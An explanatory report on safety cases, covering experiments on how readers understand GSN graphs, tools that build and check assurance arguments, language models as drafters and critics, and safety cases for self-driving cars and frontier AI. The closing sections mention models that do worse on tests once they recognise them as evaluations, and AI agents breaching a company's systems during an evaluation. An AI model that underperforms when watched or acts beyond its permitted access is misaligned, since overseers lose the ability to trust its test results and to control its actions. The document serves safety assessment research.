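A graph could pass one of these tests and fail the next. The chief medical officer might fully understand the pump's argument, including the assumption that the failures are independent, but not notice that the shared power supply makes that assumption false. An engineer might notice, but too late for the maker to change the design cheaply. Even a better design might only prevent a fault that would never have hurt anyone.

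The fourth claim is the hardest to test because serious accidents are rare. The predictions and opinions that HSE collected after the British offshore law were about the whole legal regime, and most of the safety cases written under it were prose, so they cannot show what drawing the argument as a graph added.

### Tables against diagrams

The most careful experiments concern the first claim and compare ways of presenting a security risk assessment. *Model Comprehension for Security Risk Assessment* (Labunets, Massacci and colleagues, 2017) notes that industry methods mostly use tables, while university methods mostly use diagrams. It describes the risks in a healthcare system and an online bank in both forms. The diagrams use CORAS, a graphical notation that shows threats, weaknesses, unwanted incidents and the assets they harm.

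The paper reports two studies. The first had 69 participants: 35 graduate students in Trento, Italy, and 13 graduate and 21 undergraduate students in Porto Alegre, Brazil. The paper gives a total of 83 participants for the second, in Cosenza and Trento, but its figures for those two groups, 52 and 51, add up to 103.

Participants answered questions about the risks. Labunets and colleagues scored each question's difficulty by adding up the pieces of information it gave, the relationships the reader had to follow and the judgements the reader had to make. One question asked for the worst consequence for data confidentiality that a cyber criminal or a hacker could cause. It scores 6, with three pieces of information (the data, the criminal and the hacker), two relationships (who causes what, and what it affects) and one judgement (which consequence is worst). A question about the pump such as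 "What is the cheapest attack that the guarded network prevents?" would score 3.

They marked the answers by precision, the share of a reader's answers that are correct, and recall, the share of the correct answers that the reader found. If three attacks can change the pump's drug library and a reader lists four attacks, two of them correct, her precision is 2/4, or 50 per cent, and her recall is 2/3, or 67 per cent. An experimenter needs both measures, since a reader who copied out every attack in the document would have perfect recall but poor precision.

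Tables did better than diagrams on simple questions, and in some cases on complex ones. This went against the prediction of cognitive fit theory, which holds that people solve a problem more easily when the format matches the task, so a diagram should suit questions about how things are connected. Labunets and colleagues suggested that a table can also show connections if they run in a line. For example, a reader can follow a row from left to right through a threat, the weakness it exploits, the incident and the consequence.

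A follow-up with professionals made it less likely that the result came from using students. In *Graphical vs. Tabular Notations for Risk Models*, Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi (2017) ran an online test of 61 people with an average of nine years' work experience. They compared a table, a diagram that relied on icons, and a plainer diagram with text labels, in the style of the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a common notation for software. The table had the best precision and recall, and the labelled diagram did better than the one with icons.

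The labels matter for GSN because a chief medical officer who sees a circle has to remember that it means evidence. Each node also contains text, so the notation is not purely iconic. But writing "evidence" inside the circle would take the maker almost no effort, and the experiment with professionals suggests that it might help.

The advantage of tables may not carry over to assurance arguments. Participants in these experiments looked up facts about risks, while the reviewer of an argument has to decide whether one statement is a good enough reason to believe another. A table also suits an argument less well. Every risk in an assessment can fill the same few columns, but the path from G1, the pump's top claim, to the limiter's bench tests passes through four other goals, and other paths may be longer or shorter, so a table for the whole argument would have many empty or repeated cells. The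 experiments still give the maker a good reason to use a table for a list of hazards or attack paths.

Heavner and Holloway (2017) proposed two ways to write an assurance argument for readers who find diagrams difficult, one as structured text and one as a table, and explained them with examples. Giving readers the same comprehension test on one argument, written in GSN and in these two formats, would directly test whether the graph makes the argument easier to understand.

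### What readers prefer, and where pictures help

People's liking for a diagram is poor evidence that they understand it. Labunets and colleagues had earlier compared textual and visual methods of security risk assessment with master's students. The two types were about equally effective, but the students always rated the visual ones as more effective. Labunets and colleagues also describe an experiment by Sharafi and others that compared text and diagrams for software requirements. Participants answered equally accurately with both and took considerably longer with the diagrams, but preferred them.

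Other results favour pictures, at least for speed. Volden-Freberg and Erdogan (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models*, compared two ways of marking risks on sequence diagrams, which show the order in which the parts of a system exchange messages. One group solved tasks with risks marked by graphical symbols, and the other with the same kind of information in text. The two groups understood the diagrams equally well, but the group with symbols spent 23 per cent less time per task.

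This does not contradict the experiments on tables, because both groups read a diagram and the study compared only the annotations. An earlier CORAS experiment had a similar result. Special icons made little difference to the number of correct answers, but participants finished a questionnaire faster with them than with ordinary UML diagrams.

A diagram may be most useful as an addition to text. In five experiments with 112 participants, Abrahão and others found that people understood software requirements significantly better when the specification came with sequence diagrams. But in another set of experiments, on program code, extra diagrams didn't help. The researchers thought this was because the diagrams contained no details of how the program worked. For the pump, adding a GSN diagram to a written report is likely to help only if it shows something the report doesn't make clear, such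 as how the fault tree depends on the limiter's tests.

### Finding faults

The experiments closest to the second claim are about finding hazards. Stålhane and Sindre compared written descriptions of how somebody could misuse a system with diagrams of the same situations. Participants who used a structured text found more threats related to the computer system, and more related to treating the wrong patient, than those who used a use-case diagram, which shows users and what they can do. In later experiments, text was better for finding threats related to a system's functions or its users' behaviour, while sequence diagrams were better for finding threats inside the system. The researchers concluded that a document must always keep the relevant information in the analyst's view.

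For the pump, a written account of a nurse's shift might therefore be more likely to reveal the danger of the keypad lockout, while a diagram of signals and power might be more likely to reveal the shared supply. A hospital that used only one format could miss some of the faults that the other would reveal.

These participants looked for hazards in a system, whereas a reviewer looks for faults in someone else's argument. The fallacy study with three real safety cases examined arguments, but it could not compare graphs with prose because each case existed in only one format.

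Experimenters could test this directly by planting ten errors in the pump's argument, giving half the reviewers the GSN version and the other half an equivalent text, and counting the errors each reviewer found and the sound steps each wrongly rejected. The design is simple, but finding enough reviewers would be hard. Suppose prose readers find five of the ten errors on average and graph readers find six, with a standard deviation of two in each group. The experiment would need about 63 reviewers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold. That is 126 people who understand both pumps and safety arguments, about twice the number of professionals who took part online.

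### Attack-defence trees

Broccia and colleagues carried out two experiments on attack-defence trees, which are attack trees that also show the defender's responses. The first was online with 25 people, and the second repeated it in person with 49 different people and adjusted materials. Participants answered questions about the notation's rules and meaning and used it in tasks. They also filled in a questionnaire on how easy and useful they found the trees and whether they intended to use them.

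The researchers measured how well and how efficiently participants did the tasks, and compared the scores with thresholds they had set for adequate understanding. The scores were significantly above the thresholds in both experiments, with minor differences between the two. Participants also rated the trees highly, especially for ease of use.

The results show that people can learn to read attack-defence trees, but not that a tree is better than a table, because no participant used a table. The researchers who tested the 61 professionals found that the table was best by comparing it with two diagrams. If they had only checked each format's scores against a threshold, all three might have passed.

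Broccia and colleagues also looked for links between performance and opinion. People who found the trees useful were more likely to intend to use them, and people who applied the notation better in practice rated it as more useful. None of the other links between performance and opinion was significant. Participants' ratings of how easy the trees were, for example, were a poor guide to how well they understood them. The same may be true when a hospital asks its managers whether the pump's safety case was "easy to follow".

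### Whether the notation changes the argument

Participants in all of these experiments received a finished document, but a notation might also affect the person who writes the argument. Hobbs published an experiment in 2015 on whether the notation influences the structure of a safety case argument. He later described it as "some evidence" that using GSN leads to confirmation bias.

Hobbs explains this in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (2019), a short paper for BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products. He says that a GSN author sets out to find an argument that the system is safe. This explanation concerns the top claim more than the boxes and arrows, because someone who started a prose report with "The pump is acceptably safe" would be tempted to do the same.

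The company's experience fits this reading. It had prepared assurance cases for its operating system in 2010 and every year from 2012 to 2016. Each time, it wrote one version in GSN, because auditors expected it, and another as a Bayesian network to convince its own engineers. All of them satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, it kept GSN but added eliminative induction, in which authors list reasons to doubt each claim and try to rule them out.

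The new case uncovered more than 20 problems that the earlier ones had missed. The company could fix some immediately. Others would take longer, and it submitted 13 requests to the certification body, each with a plan to fix a problem.

One problem concerned a tool that checks program code for errors. Programmers had to publish its results whenever they submitted a change for review. In earlier years, the people who wrote the case had asked programmers whether they were following this rule. The programmers said they were, and a random audit suggested the same. In 2018 the question was instead whether anyone could think of an occasion when the rule had not been followed. Some programmers said that people did not always publish new results after revising a change. These programmers had worried about this for some time, but had not thought it serious enough to report.

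This is the most concrete evidence that the way people build a case can affect how many faults they find. It comes from one company's account of its own product, with no comparison group. Some of the problems may have arisen after 2016, and a new team asking new questions might have found them without any graph. Hobbs says that ordinary audits could have found the examples he describes. But the notation was GSN in both periods, and the Bayesian network had missed the problems too, so the most likely cause of the improvement is the change in the question being asked.

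*Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, by Richard Hawkins of York, similarly argues that a better process will improve safety cases more than new notations and tools. Its method requires authors to look for ways the system may be unsafe.

### What practitioners say

Surveys can show whether people who write and review the cases believe the cases help, and what difficulties they have with them. Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues invited 39 practitioners and six academics to take part in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), and nine agreed. They were two software developers, two safety analysts, a research engineer, two assessors from a US federal agency and two university researchers, with between six and 25 years of experience. The researchers interviewed each of them for 45 to 60 minutes, then asked them to rate the importance of the benefits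 and difficulties that had come up, from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important).

| Benefit | People who mentioned it | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Communication between developers and assessors | 7 | 3.86 |
| A framework for thinking about safety | 3 | 3.86 |
| Arguments for new systems that no rules cover yet | 2 | 3.71 |
| Graphs that are easy to understand | 4 | 3.14 |

The averages match 27, 26 and 22 divided by seven, which suggests that only seven of the nine returned their ratings. If so, the difference between 3.86 and 3.71 is a single point from one person, and the order of the top three means little.

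The low rating for the graphs is more interesting, because these people chose to talk about assurance cases and could be expected to like them. They gave more weight to how the case helps people communicate and think than to how easy the graph is to read. One safety analyst said that trying to document an argument "forces you to be more rigorous in your thinking". This opinion supports the third claim, but it does not show that his designs improved.

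The seven difficulties all received average ratings above 3. In descending order of importance, they were:

1. finding one's way around a large case, especially a graphical one
2. keeping the case up to date when the software changes
3. the special skill needed to write a convincing argument
4. the complexity of the systems
5. capturing uncertainty, trust and confidence
6. the freedom a manufacturer has to overlook or omit something
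7. incomplete information, such as flawed requirements or gaps in testing

The first of these is a reason for caution about the comprehension experiments, which used short exercises. A diagram of 20 nodes may be clear when one of 2,000 is not. Five of the nine participants recommended combining graphs with text and tables. The analyst quoted above uses GSN sparingly and explains in the surrounding text why each diagram is there.

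Six participants recommended software tools despite their limitations, and three had used tools built within their own organisations. The two federal assessors said that cases written with tools were usually easier to review. Seven participants advised starting the case early and updating it often, and seven wanted more people involved in the analysis, including outside reviewers.

In later interviews, 19 practitioners with experience of real assurance cases described how they judged confidence in them. Their most common methods were peer review, looking for defeaters and comparing the case with a checklist. They preferred methods that use words and were wary of calculated confidence. The barriers they named included extra work, poor guidance, results that depend on who interprets them, and doubts about whether the methods can be trusted. The NASA researchers who tested the formulas for combining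 confidence had some of the same reservations.

### What Habli and colleagues proposed

In their review, Habli and colleagues called the evidence for the value of safety cases weak and warned that the field risked a crisis of legitimacy. They also thought Graydon's hypotheses were too separate to add up to an explanation, and pointed out that the template does not mention the type of system or the setting in which people develop it. An argument that helps the maker of a new networked pump might add nothing for the maker of a familiar mechanical one.

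One proposal is for researchers to write down how a safety case is supposed to work, step by step, and test the steps. For the pump, such a theory might say that writing the argument makes engineers ask what the limiter shares with the rate software, that they identify the power supply and redesign it, and that fewer patients suffer an overdose as a result. A researcher could watch the engineers to see whether they asked that question, without waiting for an accident.

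Researchers should also compare rival theories, including ones unfavourable to safety cases. Testing whether safety cases have any effect would be pointless, since they at least take money from other safety work. For the pump, one unfavourable theory might be that the engineers find the shared supply during the hazard analysis and the argument only records it afterwards. If so, the maker could spend the money for the argument on more hazard analysis instead.

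Habli and colleagues outlined an example study of aircraft software that would compare a safety case in GSN, a detailed hazard log, and the records that DO-178C requires. Surveys, interviews and observation would show how well each helped engineers understand and control the ways software failures contribute to hazards. Safety reports over five years of operation would show whether the software caused fewer incidents.

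They expected the effect of a clearer and more rigorous argument to depend on the system. It might make very little difference for conventional wheel-brake software on an aircraft with a pilot, but reduce incidents for software that taxis an unmanned aircraft by itself. They added that too much rigour, such as formal mathematical notation, could make the argument harder to discuss and hide uncertainties that are difficult to formalise.

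The measurements during development are essential because accident counts would take too long to show whether the graphs help. Suppose a fleet with hazard logs averages ten software incidents in five years, and GSN would cut this to seven. The GSN fleet would still have at least as many incidents as the other fleet in over a quarter of such comparisons, purely by chance.

Habli and colleagues accepted that an experiment in which the same assurance work is done twice would be expensive, and doubted that managers would approve it. They thought case studies in real projects more practical, provided that researchers observe the work as it happens and practising engineers, users and regulators take part. Evidence is also scarce for the alternatives to safety cases. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, found that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical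 software work, or even what "work" would mean.

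## Graphs written and checked by software

The practitioners Cheng and colleagues interviewed rated navigating a large case and keeping it up to date as their two most important difficulties. Many cases are far larger than the invented pump's. *Trusta* (Chen, Deng and Du, 2023) mentions one for air traffic control with over 500 pages and references to 400 other documents. If engineers revised 1 per cent of those documents each month, somebody would have to work out every month which claims the four changed documents affected.

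*ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which engineers did this mostly by hand, sometimes with no record of which claims relied on which documents. Several research groups have therefore written software that builds the argument from the engineers' files and updates it when those files change.

### Building the argument from the design

Gacek, Backes and colleagues (2014) describe a program of this kind in *Resolute*. They worked at the avionics company Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota, on a DARPA project to protect drones from hackers. Engineers first record the system's hardware, software and connections in a design language called AADL. They then write rules, each stating what is enough to establish one type of claim. The program applies the rules to every matching part of the design, so a few rules can produce a large argument.

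In one example, the claim was that a drone's motor controller obeys only its ground station. Only the ground station can send messages that pass the drone's decryption component, so the rules check that nothing else gets through:

1. Take each connection into the motor controller.
2. Accept the connection if it carries only sensor data.
3. Otherwise, require that nothing can alter its messages on the way, and that the sender is either the decryption component or a component that itself receives only decrypted messages.
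4. To establish the last condition, apply the same test to the sender, and so on back through the design.

The claim passed for one version of the design. In another version, a safety controller could send messages that bypassed decryption. Using the same rules, Resolute marked the top claim as failed, along with the claims that led down to the bypass, so an engineer could follow the marks to the cause.

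Gacek and colleagues later applied the argument to the full drone design, which had seven times as many software components. Few rules had to change. The main difficulty was that data in the real drone flowed in loops, which the step-by-step test could not handle. They wrote new rules that list every component a message can reach before decryption, then check that the motor controller is not on the list.

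The pump's maker could write a rule that counts a safeguard as independent of another part if no power supply in the design feeds both. The original pump would fail this test, and the pump with a separate supply would pass without anybody redrawing the argument. But if the engineers had left power supplies out of the design file, the software would find no supply feeding both parts and the original pump would pass too, so the rule should also require the file to list a supply for each part.

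A failed claim may still be true, because failure means only that Resolute could not support it using the rules. Resolute cannot check whether a rule is sensible, so Gacek and colleagues leave that to expert review. An expert can check a rule once instead of checking every place where the software applied it, but one bad rule can produce the same mistake in many places.

### Filling in a pattern from a table

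Many companies have no formal design file, but nearly all of them keep a table of hazards. In *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, Denney and Pai present AdvoCATE, a program from NASA's Ames Research Center that combines such a table with a GSN pattern. Each row of the table contains the text to fill the pattern's gaps and identifies the node where the new branch should join the argument.

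AdvoCATE was used to generate a safety argument for an unmanned aircraft called Swift from a table of hazards. One hazard was the loss of a power bank, which could be caused by electrical overload or by a part coming loose. The designers dealt with overload by sizing the wires correctly, and with loose parts by requiring locking fasteners and a check before each flight. AdvoCATE turned these entries into goals and strategies. The published extract of the table also lists a switch that sticks open, with no safeguard, so the generated argument ends in a goal with nothing beneath it.

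Colleagues of Denney and Pai used the method to build an argument of more than 2,000 nodes from over 500 requirements for a model of a twin-engine aircraft. The argument restates the table in another form, so nobody needs to read every node to learn what the table contains, and a hazard missing from the table is also missing from the argument. Reviewers would do better to read the pattern and the table closely and use the diagram to find gaps like the one under the switch. Denney and Pai expect automation to save time and prevent badly formed arguments, but they call this a hypothesis.

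### What logic can check

AdvoCATE checks the form of an argument whenever somebody saves it. It looks for cycles, duplicate labels and more than one top goal, and users can choose whether each counts as an error or a warning. Users can also ask whether every claim leads to evidence, or whether a certain type of claim has two independent kinds of support.

These checks ignore what the nodes mean. To find a contradiction between two claims, software needs them in a form it can calculate with. In Trusta, each goal also has a formula, and a program called a constraint solver tests whether the formulas below a goal guarantee the goal's own formula. Rushby gives the example of a system that must respond within 10 milliseconds. Suppose its subsystems and their connections already use all 10 milliseconds. If an engineer's change makes one subsystem a millisecond slower, a solver can report that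 the top claim no longer follows.

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 project has similar software, a set of tools called Clarissa. According to *Assuring Transformative Technologies* (Bloomfield, 2024), Clarissa translates a case from Adelard's editor into a program in the logic language Prolog, and another program, s(CASP), then reasons about the claims. The project also stores reusable "theories", which explain why a type of argument step is sound. In a case study of a reactor's shutdown system, ten general theories were enough to explain the core of the argument. Bloomfield wants reviewers to concentrate on the theories and whether they apply, as with Resolute's rules.

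The table shows how far such tools could help with the pump.

| Fault in the pump's argument | Can logic find it? |
|---|---|
| The goal about typing errors has no support | Yes |
| The signature checker and the software update vouch for each other | Yes, if the author has drawn both links |
| One branch assumes that the pump is always on the network, another that it never is | Yes, if the author expresses both in the same symbols |
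| The maker cites tests on a steady power supply to show that no shared fault exists | No |
| The hazard list omits a hazard | No |

Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* illustrates the limit of software checking with an invented company called the Desert Bank. A computer told that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers can prove that the Desert Bank is next to a river. Every step is valid, but "bank" means a company in the first premise and the edge of a river in the second.

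The pump's argument could go wrong in the same way. An engineer might call the limiter "independent" because it works without the rate software, and a colleague might write a rule that multiplies the failure rates of independent parts. The checking software would then apply the rule to the limiter and the rate software, although they share a power supply.

Graydon surveyed 20 papers that proposed making assurance arguments more formal and found no substantial evidence of a benefit in any of them. Six of the papers claimed or implied that mechanical checks would justify more confidence. But Greenwell and colleagues found seven kinds of fallacy in three real safety cases, and none was strictly a fault of logical form, so a proof checker might have missed all 45 entries on their lists of fallacies.

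Formal arguments also take more work to write, and fewer people can read them. A technician who could object to assumption A2, that the failures are independent, might not recognise it when it is written as a formula. Rushby, one of the researchers in the survey, had suggested a different use for the logic, in which a reviewer removes an assumption and sees which claims fail. For the pump, removing A2 would make G7, the claim about the frequency of overdoses, fail along with every claim above it. The reviewer would learn how much depends on A2, though not whether it is true. Graydon credits only Rushby with acknowledging that the benefits still needed testing.

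### Language models as authors and critics

Translating a case into logic is slow, so the Clarissa team uses language models to help. Bloomfield's 2024 slides report that the translation is about 96 per cent accurate on anonymised claims based on real cases. At that rate, if errors are independent, the model has about a 36 per cent chance of mistranslating at least one of the 11 goals in the pump's small argument. A case with 200 claims would have about eight errors for somebody to find, and a proof built on a mistranslated claim could look as sound as any other.

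Language models can also draft the argument. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 to break goals into subgoals, and a person could correct the results. The drafts were between 50 and 80 per cent similar to cases written by people. All three models are now several generations old, so these scores don't describe current models. Similarity would be a poor guide to quality even for newer models, because "the limiter works in 99 of every 100 cases" is very similar to "the limiter works in 999 of every 1,000 cases", but the first would allow ten times as many overdoses from the motor.

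A model may be safer to use for criticizing an argument than for writing one. Suppose it suggests 40 reasons to doubt the pump's argument, of which 37 are worthless, and an engineer needs 15 minutes to judge each, so reviewing them all takes ten hours. If one of the other three is the shared power supply, the review is worthwhile, and the worthless ones do no harm beyond the delay. When a model writes the argument, its mistakes end up in the case unless somebody notices them. The advantage disappears if the maker treats a short list of doubts as proof that few exist.

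### Cases as graphs with text

Ikhwantri and Marijan used drafts by language models in their 2026 study, which covers the 39 drone arguments, seven GSN cases written by people and 217 written by GPT-4o. They treated each case as a graph with text on its nodes and trained graph neural networks, which learn from each node's text and its neighbours' text, to do two tasks.

In link prediction, the program is given two nodes and estimates whether a link should join them. The score is the chance that it rates a real link above a false one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the scores on human-written cases. The first four programs are graph networks, and the last is a small language model that was given six examples of node pairs.

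| Program | Learned from human cases | Learned from machine cases | Learned from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniGraph | 0.855 | 0.667 | 0.868 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.796 | 0.636 | 0.768 |
| GAT | 0.704 | 0.513 | 0.609 |
| GCN | 0.687 | 0.490 | 0.599 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.588 | 0.592 | 0.570 |

Ikhwantri and Marijan recommend combining human and machine cases, which worked better than machine cases alone. But adding machine cases to the human ones made three of the four networks worse and helped the fourth, UniGraph, only slightly. The language model's low score is also weak evidence about today's much larger models.

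A reviewer could use such a program to ask why two nodes have no link. She couldn't use it to judge whether an existing link is justified, because it has only learned which nodes authors usually connect. Most authors would connect the bench tests to the claim about the limiter, so the program would probably accept that link regardless of which power supply the bench used.

The other task was to tell human-written cases from machine-written ones. The two best networks classified about 97 per cent of the 72 test cases correctly, and the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.94 across six networks. But 61 of the 72 cases were machine-written, so a program that always answered "machine" would be right 85 per cent of the time and have an F1 score of about 0.92.

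The networks may have been detecting the format of the cases rather than who wrote them. Every machine-written case is in GSN, whereas 39 of the 46 human-written ones are drone arguments in another format, so the format would often be enough to tell them apart. The original machine-written cases also had no recorded links, and Ikhwantri and Marijan had GPT-4o add them. They acknowledge that the networks may have picked up traces of that step.

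They also compared GPT-4o's cases with human versions. The links matched poorly, with F1 scores of 0.18 in one collection and 0.50 in the other. They concluded that the model reproduced content better than structure, because it recovered between 75 and 99 per cent of the human nodes. But their formula counts a node as recovered without requiring any minimum similarity, and the average similarity of the texts was only about 0.04 to 0.11. The high recovery rate may therefore show mainly that the model wrote enough nodes.

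A verdict of "machine-written" would give the chief medical officer a reason to ask who had checked the case. Neither that verdict nor one of "human-written" would be evidence about whether the pump is safe.

### NASA's question and the reply

*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025), a NASA report, examines whether there is any science behind using language models to write or check assurance arguments. Graydon and Lehman had noticed growing enthusiasm for the idea, including in a US aviation roadmap that suggested generating certification documents automatically. According to Parasoft, a company that sells software-testing tools, the report cautioned against using the models to draft such arguments.

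Parasoft replies that the models are useful if developers restrict them to sources that people can verify. This would stop a model from inventing a test report, but the model could still cite a real report for a claim that the report doesn't support. Logical checks can't detect that fault either.

A better reply is that people do the job badly. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) asks whether AI would do any better. The two reviewers in the fallacy study both noticed only five of 31 faults, so a model doesn't need to be perfect to be useful. Bloomfield thinks that people must justify using AI for now, but may have to justify not using it in future. This view is closer to NASA's than it sounds, because it leaves the burden of proof with the supporters of AI today.

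Bloomfield also distinguishes people who produce good cases because they struggle from those who produce good cases despite struggling. If engineers come to understand their system through the effort of writing, a model that writes the case for them removes the main benefit. If the effort is mostly formatting and cross-referencing, the model saves time with little loss.

BlackBerry QNX's experience suggests that at least some of the effort of writing a safety case matters. A model drafting the case from the company's files would probably have missed the lapses in publishing code-check results, as the earlier authors did, because no programmer had reported them. The model could still have suggested the question that revealed the problem, but somebody would have had to ask the programmers.

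## Safety cases for learning systems and frontier AI

Much of the pump's safety argument depends on someone being able to say in full what the software is supposed to do. The programmers at BlackBerry QNX knew this about their code, but engineers who train a program on examples often cannot specify it completely.

Suppose the pump's maker adds a warning program that monitors the patient's blood pressure and predicts dangerous falls. Nobody can write down every dangerous pattern, so the maker uses machine learning, in which a computer adjusts the program's many internal numbers until its answers match recorded cases. The maker can still set a target, such as catching 98 of every 100 falls, but the target doesn't specify which two the program misses. No line of code corresponds to a requirement, so little can be traced in the way DO-178C demands.

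The strength of the evidence depends on the test data. If the maker tests the program on 1,000 recorded falls, 20 of them by dialysis patients, the program could miss ten of those 20 and ten of the others and still detect 98 per cent of the falls.

Retraining can also make evidence out of date, even when it improves the program. Suppose a new version misses only 15 of the 1,000 falls, but the old version caught nine of those 15. A clinical review of the old version's misses does not describe the new one. After an ordinary software change, an engineer can follow the links to the claims it affects. But retraining may alter every internal number, so the pessimistic rules for change would put every claim about the program in doubt.

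Larger systems add to these difficulties. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover what a large model can do only after training it. Many organisations also build on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice, so they cannot freeze the version they assessed.

### Self-driving cars

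Car makers met these problems before chatbot developers did, because a self-driving car has to recognise pedestrians and nobody can specify in code what a pedestrian looks like. In 2021 researchers at York published Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method with six stages, each with a GSN pattern that engineers fill in.

1. **Scoping.** Identify what the learned component does in the car and which hazards it can contribute to.
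2. **Requirements.** Turn the car's safety requirements into measurable ones, such as how often the component must detect a pedestrian at 50 metres.
3. **Data.** Show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. **Learning.** Justify the type of model and the way the engineers trained it.
5. **Verification.** Test the model on data that its developers have not seen.
6. **Deployment.** Show that the model still works in the car, with the car's own cameras and computer.

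The second stage of the argument needs care because misses in successive frames may not be independent. Suppose the component misses a pedestrian in 7 of every 100 camera frames, and the car brakes in time if the component detects her in any of five frames. If the misses were independent, it would miss her in all five about 1.7 times in a million. But if it misses her in one frame because of her dark coat, it is likely to miss her in the next for the same reason. Multiplying the probabilities is then wrong, as it was for the pumps that shared a power supply.

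AMLAS covers one component, whereas UL 4600, which the American standards body Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole vehicle. The standard gives safety case authors long lists of topics to consider and requires an independent assessment, but sets no pass mark for road tests. Companies must also attach safety performance indicators to their claims, much like the pump maker's monthly limit on software failures. A company might set a limit of one late pedestrian detection per 100,000 kilometres.

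Counting deaths is a slow way to show that self-driving cars are safe. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were as safe as American drivers. A company that retrains its software every few months would have to argue each time that the miles driven with earlier versions still count as evidence.

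Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, published its safety case framework in 2021. Its top claim is that the vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicles are safe in normal driving, safe when something fails, and safe under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events; the company finds and fixes safety problems; and the company is trustworthy. The last claim covers the kind of organisational fault that brought down the Nimrod. The public framework omits the evidence for these claims, so outsiders can criticise how Aurora has divided up the problem but cannot check whether the claims are true.

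Legal requirements are developing unevenly. In January 2026 the UN's working party on automated vehicles approved a draft regulation that would require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system and a safety case for the driving system. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the standard of a careful and competent human driver, but the government did not plan to have the full scheme working until 2027. At the start of 2026, US federal law did not require a safety case.

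### Two proposals from 2024

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose models. Users may ask them for almost anything, whereas a self-driving car has one job. In 2024 two groups proposed that developers should write safety cases for frontier systems.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, treat a safety case as a way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk. A case has four parts: an objective, arguments, evidence and a scope that specifies the setting in which the argument holds. The paper deals mainly with release to users.

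Joshua Clymer and three colleagues, in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), concentrated on catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They sorted the possible arguments into four types:

- **Inability:** the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried or if somebody misused it.
- **Control:** the system might be able to, but the measures around it would stop it.
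- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause a catastrophe but will behave as its developers intend.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that have proved credible judge the system to be safe.

The types form a rough sequence. A weak model needs only the first, and its developer has to move on to the others as the model becomes more capable. The evidence also gets harder to produce, because testing what a system does is easier than testing what it would do in a situation that has not arisen.

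### An argument from inability

Inability arguments are the most developed of the four types. In 2024 Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template in CAE notation for an inability argument about cyberattacks. It starts from ways a model could add to the risk, derives test tasks from them and connects the tasks to test results. The version below applies that approach to the hospital that uses the invented pump. Each statement is supported by those indented beneath it.

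- C1. Releasing the model does not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks on hospitals.
  - C2. The release could add to the risk only by helping unskilled attackers, by helping skilled ones or by letting the model attack on its own.
    - E1. Study of past attacks and interviews with security specialists.
  - C3. The model cannot help an unskilled attacker enough to take over a hospital device.
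    - C4. If it could, it would be able to complete at least one of 12 test tasks.
      - E2. Specialists' analysis of the steps that every such attack needs.
    - C5. The model cannot complete any of the 12 tasks.
      - C6. The testers got the best performance out of the model that anyone could.
        - E3. Records of the tools, instructions and extra training they tried.
      - C7. The model failed every task in every attempt.
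        - E4. Test results.
  - C8. The model cannot help a skilled attacker enough to matter (undeveloped).
  - C9. The model cannot carry out an attack on its own (undeveloped).

C3 follows from C4 and C5. If a dangerous model would pass at least one task, and this model can pass none, it is not dangerous in that way. All the doubt is in the claims themselves, and C6 is the weakest.

Part of the problem is statistical. If the model fails a task 60 times in a row, its chance of success could still be as high as about 5 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who can check his own results would have a 99.4 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The developer can reduce this uncertainty by running more tests.

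More runs of the same kind would not reveal a better way of using the model. A company may give ten testers a month, whereas thousands of users will have a year, and one of them may find instructions or supporting software that the testers never tried. E3 can show how hard the testers looked, but not which methods they missed. The argument infers that the model cannot do something because the testers failed to make it do so, which Greenwell and colleagues would class as arguing from ignorance unless the search was thorough.

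The model may also behave differently under test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to work with OpenAI showing that awareness of being evaluated changes models' behaviour. A limiter on a test bench cannot be aware of the test. If a model recognises the 12 tasks as a test and therefore does worse on them, the results in E4 may be accurate but of little use to the developer.

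Inability arguments also expire. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. No developer could plausibly claim C9 for the models involved, so a safety case for those models would have to rest on control or trustworthiness.

### Confidence by a panel of language models

Goemans's template supplies a structure but no measure of confidence in the result. Stephen Barrett and five colleagues tried to add one in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). They applied Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, to an inability argument about cyber misuse and needed a probability for each of its lowest-level claims.

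For these they adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, read one another's anonymous reasons, and revise over several rounds. In their version, language models played all the experts. One purpose was to make the estimates easier to reproduce and inspect, since anyone can rerun the panel and read its reasoning, which is rarely possible with a committee.

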